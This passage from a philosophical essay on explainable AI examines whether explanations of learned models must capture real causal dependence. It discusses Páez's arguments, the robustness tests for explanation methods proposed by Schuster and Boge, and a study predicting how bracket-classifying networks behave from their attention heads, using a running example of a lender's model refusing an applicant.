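However, the main test of success reintroduces the criterion, because someone who correctly predicts what the model would do with a changed application knows how its output depends on the inputs. Páez replies that success can fall short of truth, because people cannot verify many counterfactual claims and have to accept them on the basis of a theory. This is a good point about the climate, since nobody can repeat the last century with less carbon dioxide, but it is much weaker for learned models, because the lender can rerun Ana's application with changes in moments.

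An explanation can be useful for some purposes without capturing real dependence. A broker who knows the "P or H" rule could make money by sending the lender only clients who have low debt and live in unmarked postcodes. The lender would approve all of them as long as they resembled past applicants. Páez could fairly say that the broker knows enough for his purposes. But the broker's knowledge is partly about who pays late in which postcodes, and he would lose money once that changed.

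One of Páez's own examples has a related problem. He cites a list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke that performed about as well as support vector machines, a more complicated kind of model. Its designers extracted the rules from patient data, so if a doctor uses the list well, she understands it, and perhaps something about strokes, but this is not evidence that she understands any other model.

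Páez's best reply is that true explanations often fail to help people. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images. In a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included a study with users. These findings are a good reason to test explanations on people, but they don't justify accepting false ones. Páez himself says that a surrogate must be "causal enough" for its users. He would give scientists more detail and tolerate more spurious correlations elsewhere, but tolerating them is harmless only if nobody acts on them.

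### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge defend pluralism, the view that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. A physicist might explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, while someone else might describe how sunlight bends as it enters raindrops. Which explanation is better depends on what the listener wants to understand.

This is compatible with requiring both explanations to be true. Schuster and Boge say themselves that a trustworthy explanation of a learned model should reflect the processes behind its predictions. Their difficulty is how to tell whether it does, since researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare it with. They propose two tests:

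- **Robustness of the method.** One method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for clearly different ones.
- **Robustness of the explanation.** Several methods with the same goal should agree about the same case or model, but should not agree when the cases or models are clearly different.

They would apply these tests in that order, so that an unreliable method cannot contribute to the agreement. For a single input-output pair z, two methods with explanations X and Y agree if

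d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε,

where φ converts the second explanation into the same format as the first, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference we are willing to accept.

The idea comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if instruments with different weaknesses all produce it. Applying it to explanation methods has exposed problems. In one study that Schuster and Boge cite, adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's predictions stayed the same. In other studies they cite, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

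Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. On the lender's records, measures of sufficiency, measures of necessity and conditional Shapley values all rate Ana's postcode exactly as highly as her late payments. Their agreement is not evidence that the model uses postcodes. An analyst who changes the postcode and reruns the model will find that the prediction stays the same.

The test of a single method can even fail a correct one. Schuster and Boge suggest that researchers could usually compare two models by how far their outputs differ. Suppose one model uses L and another uses P, but both give the same outputs on all the lender's records. By this measure the models are identical and should receive similar explanations, so a method that correctly cites late payments for one and postcodes for the other would fail. Schuster and Boge also allow measures that account for a model's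 internal structure, which would be essential in cases like this one.

Methods can agree and still be wrong, so Schuster and Boge treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how strongly passing them is associated with being correct. They also think consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. This view is too pessimistic for the lender, which can check a claim about late payments directly. It is more reasonable for images, where researchers may disagree about whether to remove an object by greying it out, blurring it or painting in a background, and each choice can give a different answer.

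### Prediction without causation

The most direct challenge to the criterion is an experiment in which people predict a model's behaviour from an internal sign that may not cause it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could solve the task with either of two rules:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
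- **Nesting:** accept it only if every closing bracket also has an earlier opening bracket to match.

Both rules accept `(())`, but only the counting rule accepts `())(`. Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so the networks could reach almost perfect accuracy with either. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

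Before looking at the networks' answers on the test strings, the researchers could examine the attention heads on ordinary strings. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far, which a network would need to detect to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68 per cent of those that rejected most of the test strings had such a head.

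Li and colleagues compared how well a network's behaviour can be predicted from this sign and from the settings its developers chose for training, such as the number of layers. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen one of the others. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
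|---|---|---|
| Attention heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the networks was unnecessary for familiar settings. The attention heads were much more informative for unfamiliar ones, although they too became less reliable.

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They distinguished violation-detecting heads, which attend most to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, from sign-matching heads, which do so only if the string also ends at such a position and otherwise attend most to the other positions. Equalising attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a network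 would follow the rule, even though the heads apparently worked against it.

The paper's appendix qualifies this result. For the ablations, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings, but for their main predictions they used behaviour on ordinary strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations on the test strings. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, equalising attention tended to weaken nesting for both types, so the sign that predicted behaviour in advance did not clearly suppress it. Heads classified on the test strings also predicted nesting, with 94 per cent precision, but finding them requires the same data whose results are to be predicted.

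A second task, in which 79 language models turned statements into questions, separated prediction from causal effect more clearly. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main verb's "does" to the front, but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would choose "doesn't". In 59 models, an early attention head focused on the main auxiliary, and 76 per cent of those models usually chose correctly. Disrupting these heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point. However, the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models usually chose correctly, so knowing about the head improved the prediction only modestly.

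The experiments also give defenders of prediction a good argument against relying on a single causal test. In the bracket task, equalising attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on unusual ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, so an ablation with no effect on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a component has no role on unusual ones.

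Li and colleagues describe their position as instrumentalist, meaning that a scientific idea is good enough if it predicts what we observe, whether or not it describes a real mechanism. They compare their work to genetic studies that link red hair to a person's response to painkillers. An anaesthetist could use hair colour to predict how a patient will respond, but dyeing the patient's hair would not change the response. The same would be true of the attention heads if they are a by-product of learning the nesting rule. Training would have produced both the heads and the behaviour, so the heads could be used to predict what a network will do even though they don't cause it.

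The heads can still help someone find an explanation. A researcher who sees them may infer that the network follows the nesting rule. That rule implies which changes to a string would change the output. If the inference is correct, the rule meets the input-dependence version of the criterion and explains why the network rejects `())(`. The heads are evidence for that explanation. Finding the heads also involves examining the network, so the prediction meets the source version even if they have no effect on the output.

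### Whether the name matters

An instrumentalist could reply that it makes no difference whether we call a predictive sign an explanation. Páez also thinks the word "explanation" is largely irrelevant as long as people gain understanding. This seems right for a company that is deciding whether to release a model and wants to know where it will fail. If a sign reliably identifies models that will fail, the company should use it without waiting for someone to trace the cause.

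Whether something is called an explanation matters when people rely on it without being able to test it. Someone who hears that the model refused her "because of" her postcode will reasonably assume that a different postcode could have helped. If the lender means only that people in her postcode usually get refused, it can call that a summary or a trend, as Rudin proposes. The lender loses nothing by doing so, and everyone can still use correlations where they are suitable.

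In return, defenders of the criterion should concede that an explanation need not trace the steps inside the model or be right about inputs nobody is asking about. But an answer to Ana has to cite something that made a difference to the decision to refuse her. If the lender cannot find out what did, it should say so, and it would then have trouble justifying its use of the model at all under Regulation B.
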